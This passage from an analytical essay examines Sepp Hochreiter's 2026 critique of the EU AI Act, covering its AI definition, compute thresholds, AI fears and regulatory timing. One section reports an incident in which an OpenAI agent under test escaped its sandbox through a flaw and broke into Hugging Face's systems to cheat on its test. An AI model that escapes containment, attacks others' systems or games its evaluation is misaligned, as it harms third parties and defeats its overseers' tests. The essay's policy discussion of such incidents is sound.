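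It is less clear whether the Act applies when a lab publishes its model. Under Article 3(10), making a model available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A university group that posts its weights alongside a paper probably isn't engaged in commercial activity. But if the release also promotes the professor's company, a regulator could consider it commercial, so a lab in that position would benefit from recording its training data from the start.

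## His 2026 criticism and the rules he would accept

Hochreiter made his most detailed known comments on the finished AI Act in the interview that Judex published on 25 August 2026. They were discussing system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Judex said that somebody could easily write harmful ones and asked whether the Act made sense in that context. Hochreiter called the subject complex, recalled his emails with members of the European Parliament, and then criticised how the law defines AI and general-purpose AI.

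### The definition of AI and the sine function

According to Hochreiter, the Act treats anything as AI if it turns an input into an output through complex calculations. "The sine function does that too", he told Judex. The function turns an angle into a number, which any scientific calculator can do, and a law that covered it would cover nearly all software.

The Act's actual definition is narrower than Hochreiter's, which mentions input and output but omits autonomy and inference. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

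The autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly. A person may still have to type in the input, so a calculator might well qualify. Under the Act, a system "may" adapt after its release, so it doesn't have to keep learning.

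The word "infers" excludes the calculator, although in everyday language one could say that a calculator infers the sine of an angle. The Commission also applies the word to how developers build a system. They must use a technique that lets the system derive its own way from input to output, as a spam filter does when it learns from emails people have labelled. Older expert systems count too, because they draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors or other specialists have encoded. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow "rules defined solely by natural persons".

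Hochreiter's example fails because mathematicians worked out how to compute a sine and programmers copied the method into the calculator, so it falls under that exclusion. The German AI Association's similar complaint about spreadsheets fails for the same reason. The National Law Review lists spreadsheets, databases and manually programmed scripts among the software that the guidelines exclude. Hochreiter's objection would have been stronger against the Commission's 2021 proposal, which included "statistical approaches" among the techniques that make software AI.

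His calculator example is harder to dismiss if a developer instead trains a neural network on a million angles and their sines until its answers nearly match the calculator's. The network does the same job, but it comes much closer to the legal definition of AI because it learned its method from data. Whether a program is AI therefore depends partly on how developers built it, which a user can't tell from the answers.

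The guidelines are least convincing on simple statistics. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples. A bank might use logistic regression to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The method fits its weights to past cases, which looks a lot like supervised learning, and the guidelines count supervised learning as an AI technique. The European Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that such systems have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This reason is awkward because a system can count as AI without being able to adapt.

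The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, criticized the first version of the guidelines in February 2025 in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of an AI system means.

Whether a calculator counts as AI makes little difference, because the Act would treat it as minimal risk and impose almost no duties. The question matters for the bank because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Hochreiter admitted that AI is "very hard to define", and he is right that lawmakers haven't found a clean boundary, but the calculator he chose as an example clearly falls outside the Act's definition.

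### General-purpose AI and the 10^23 line

Hochreiter's other example was general-purpose AI. He said that "what they wrote in" was something trained with 10^23 floating-point operations, but that number does not appear in the Act. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 51 sets a threshold for systemic risk of 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times higher than the figure he gave.

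The lower figure comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. They count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that forecasts the weather or a factory's electricity use doesn't qualify, however much computation its training took. The test is only indicative, so the Commission can include a smaller model that is unusually versatile or exclude a larger one that is good at only a few things.

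The idea of using computation as a measure goes back to the negotiations. In Science Media Center Germany's *Transkript AI Act SMC Press Briefing* (2023), a speaker expected lawmakers to tie the rules for "high-impact models" to the effort of training them. The Commission later used the same kind of measure to judge whether a model is general.

A model from Hochreiter's own group shows how arbitrary the result can be. In 2025 researchers at NXAI and JKU presented xLSTM 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is:

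6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.3 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 3 percent below the threshold, though the formula is approximate and an exact count could differ slightly. Training on roughly 80 billion more tokens, an increase of 3.5 percent, would have taken the model over it. Yet a language model doesn't learn a new range of tasks from that much extra text. It can summarise, translate or answer questions about as well on either side of the threshold.

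Computation measures the effort that went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to its generality. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP can usually do much more than one trained with 10^21, but near the threshold the relationship is too weak to show which models are more general. Developers can also get more ability out of the same computation by choosing better data. Much of xLSTM's saving in computation comes when it generates text, which a limit on training doesn't measure.

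There is still a good practical case for the 10^23 threshold. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and an authority can check it afterwards from the hardware and the hours. A test of generality would need a long list of tasks, and developers would argue about the list or train their models to pass it. Misclassifying a model near the threshold also has fairly minor consequences. A developer whose model is just above it has the four basic duties, or two if the model is open source, and the heavier duties normally start at a hundred times as much computation.

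Many of the models Hochreiter wants to build are far from general. In stol.it's *Forscher arbeiten an KI mit mehr Weltverständnis*, he saw a chance for Europe in small models for industry, which don't need to know all about Goethe or the Renaissance. The 10^23 threshold is irrelevant to those models, but it matters if his group trains a somewhat larger language model and NXAI brings it to market.

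### The fears he shares and the fears he rejects

Judex asked Hochreiter whether all the well-known fears about AI were unfounded. "Yes, almost all", he said, and then named several he considers justified. The Act deals with some of these, but the weight it gives them does not match his level of concern.

| Fear | Hochreiter's view | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts people into a bubble of their own prejudices | Justified | Very little; the EU's law on online platforms covers recommendation feeds |
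| AI manipulates people, including voters | Justified | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm; treats AI meant to sway votes as high-risk |
| A few companies monopolise AI | Justified | Very little; this is mainly a matter for competition law |
| AI takes people's jobs | Unjustified; he expects more new jobs than lost ones | Regulates AI in hiring and management but doesn't protect jobs |
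| AI wipes out humanity | Unjustified | Makes providers of the largest models assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control |

His worry about monopoly is partly cultural. He said a chatbot trained on texts by Americans passes on American moral ideas, and that Europe will lose its cultural knowledge if nobody feeds it into the models. When Judex asked what politicians could do, he answered that "we are too late" and that nobody can tell American companies which training data to use. He suggested that Europe at least preserve its culture well, so that people can later check what was really in the books.

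The EU has more influence here than he suggests. It can set conditions for any company that sells in Europe, and the Act already requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. A summary can show readers how much of the data came from each source, though it won't add more Austrian novels to it.

On extinction, Hochreiter argues that AI is a tool like the car or the computer. "People kill people", he said, and AI may make killing more efficient, but it does only what somebody has taught it and has no will of its own. When Judex mentioned drones in Ukraine, Hochreiter replied that the same technology can water and fertilise wheat fields more precisely. This supports regulating the use rather than the technology, as requested in the 2023 letters. The AI Act does not cover the drones, however, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

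He went into more detail three weeks later in a statement to APA, the Austrian news agency. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for an industry-wide pause in the West to gain one or two years. According to News.at's *Experten bremsen Erwartungen an verlangsamte KI-Entwicklung* (2026), Hochreiter saw a "fundamental misunderstanding of the technology" behind such warnings. He said today's AI lacks real reasoning, its own motivation and a physical understanding of the world. He also said that it can't suddenly want to rule the world, and that people who fear this are projecting human nature onto it.

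This answers the worry that a machine will develop ambitions by itself. Many researchers have a different worry, that a system pursuing a goal people gave it will take a harmful step because that step helps it reach the goal. A system could do this without having a will or any wish to dominate anyone.

### Familiarity first, rules later

Hochreiter told Judex that his one recommendation to politicians would be to reduce fear of AI, both in the public and in companies. He thinks people who are familiar with AI will misuse it less and get more out of it. When Judex asked whether that meant no regulation, Hochreiter said it didn't and compared AI to the car, saying that there would be a great many accidents without rules. He said AI "of course" needs guidelines, laws and standards for its use, "but only once people are using AI and are familiar with it".

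The best argument for this order is that lawmakers who regulate a technology early are guessing about it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products and uses. Then ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add a chapter for models with no single intended use. In 2026 they postponed and rewrote parts of the rest, before the main high-risk duties had applied. Early British law on cars is another example. Until 1896, it required somebody to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle on the road, which made little sense for a light motor car.

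But cars also show the danger of waiting to regulate. The United States had no general federal safety standards for new cars until the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on its roads. Half a century of familiarity with cars hadn't given Americans seat belts or steering columns that collapsed in a crash, which manufacturers had been slow to provide.

Familiarity helps least when the person at risk isn't the user. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects may never learn that the company used one. Although she is the one who loses out on the job, only the employer can become familiar with the program and learn to use it more sensibly.

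Hochreiter also did not say how to judge when people would be familiar enough. Hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots by 2026, so by his own standard the time for chatbot rules may have come. His remark about training data is another argument for earlier rules. If Europe is already too late to influence what American models know about its culture, then waiting did harm there, and it could do harm with monopolies too, which are easier to prevent than to break up.

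In September he focused more on what to regulate than on when. News.at reports that he told APA rules should apply to applications "that reach the end user" and leave basic research alone. He called slowing research "counterproductive", arguing that engineers made cars safe by building, testing and improving them, and that nobody can make a technology safe before it exists. He favoured keeping development as open as possible. He also worried about "the freedom to compute" and thought a forced slowdown could bring authoritarian intervention in society.

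Much of the AI Act meets these conditions. It exempts scientific research, and its high-risk duties apply mostly to finished systems with a particular use. It doesn't ration computing power, so the worry about authoritarian controls applies more to Amodei's proposal than to the Act. The car comparison even supports one of the Act's more burdensome requirements, the conformity assessment for high-risk AI. A manufacturer in Europe can't sell a new type of car until an authority has approved it, and the assessment follows a similar idea, although in many cases providers may assess their own systems.

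He would presumably still object to Chapter V, which attaches duties to a model before anyone knows what it will be used for. The law professor Matthias Kettemann, whom APA quoted in the same report, sees that part of the Act as a strength because it links duties to a model's abilities. Kettemann called Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet "unproven and unprovable", but he thought that voluntary openness by AI companies, however valuable, was no substitute for legal accountability.

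### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PR Daily's *After an AI attacked on its own, OpenAI promises transparency — later* summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agent got out through a security flaw and attacked Hugging Face to obtain information that would help it cheat on the test. OpenAI said no human had directed the attack.

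Hochreiter called this "a pure PR stunt" when Judex raised it. He said that nothing had broken out by itself, because an AI system does nothing without a prompt, and that somebody must have given it internet access. If prompted to look for every possible way to reach a result, he said, the system would list them, and a computer carrying out its instructions wouldn't know that it was supposed to be locked in. He thought a prompt that ruled out certain methods would have led to a different outcome.

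Some suspicion is reasonable, because a company that describes its product as dangerously capable is also advertising it. Kettemann noted that a slowdown would hardly threaten Anthropic's business. But OpenAI was admitting that its software had attacked another company, which is a damaging way to advertise. The German commentator Weiß (2026) argued in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* that cynical readings like this one distract people from taking the risks seriously. By 8 August, before the interview appeared, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all acknowledged hacking abilities in tests, according to Kurier's *Nach Vorfällen* (2026).

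Hochreiter's technical explanation is better than the label he put on it. Like OpenAI, he says the agent was working on a task from people and had no ambitions of its own. But he assumes that somebody let it onto the internet, while OpenAI describes an exploit. His explanation is also more worrying than he seems to think, because if an ordinary instruction to find a result can lead to a break-in, a developer can harm others without bad intentions. Finding a flaw, guessing where useful information might be and going to get it also looks a good deal like reasoning in the practical sense, which he says today's AI lacks.

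On 13 October 2026 about 300 experts from 27 countries published an open letter, which News.at's *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen* (2026) describes. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known pioneers of neural networks, signed it. The letter warned that attacks like the one on Hugging Face could happen again and damage critical infrastructure. The signatories wanted:

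- independent checks of new models for possible risks;
- international standards for tests, with the test environment physically separated from the internet by default;
- a duty to report cases in which an AI system gets out of control.

They wanted these measures to be mandatory and said voluntary promises such as those between President Trump and the technology companies were not enough.

The letter is close to Hochreiter's view on sandboxes. He told Judex that internet access "shouldn't really happen" in a closed sandbox, and the signatories want to make that a rule. But Hochreiter would regulate only what reaches the end user, which would exclude such a rule. OpenAI's agent harmed Hugging Face during a test, when it had no end users, so a law based on his principle would apply too late for accidents of that kind. The AI Act has some of the same weakness, because it exempts much of the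 testing that companies do before a product reaches the market.

Many colleagues who share some of Hochreiter's doubts about the more dramatic forecasts still want rules now. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of statements on Amodei's proposal, researchers supported regulation and evaluation and described the risks as real but hard to measure. Hinton went further in a lecture in Vienna in October, where he called for curated training data, regulation, and developers who nurture a caring attitude in AI, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026). Hochreiter had told Judex that one can also raise a child to be a criminal. Both men think an AI system's behaviour depends on what people teach it, and Hinton sees that as a reason to regulate the teaching.
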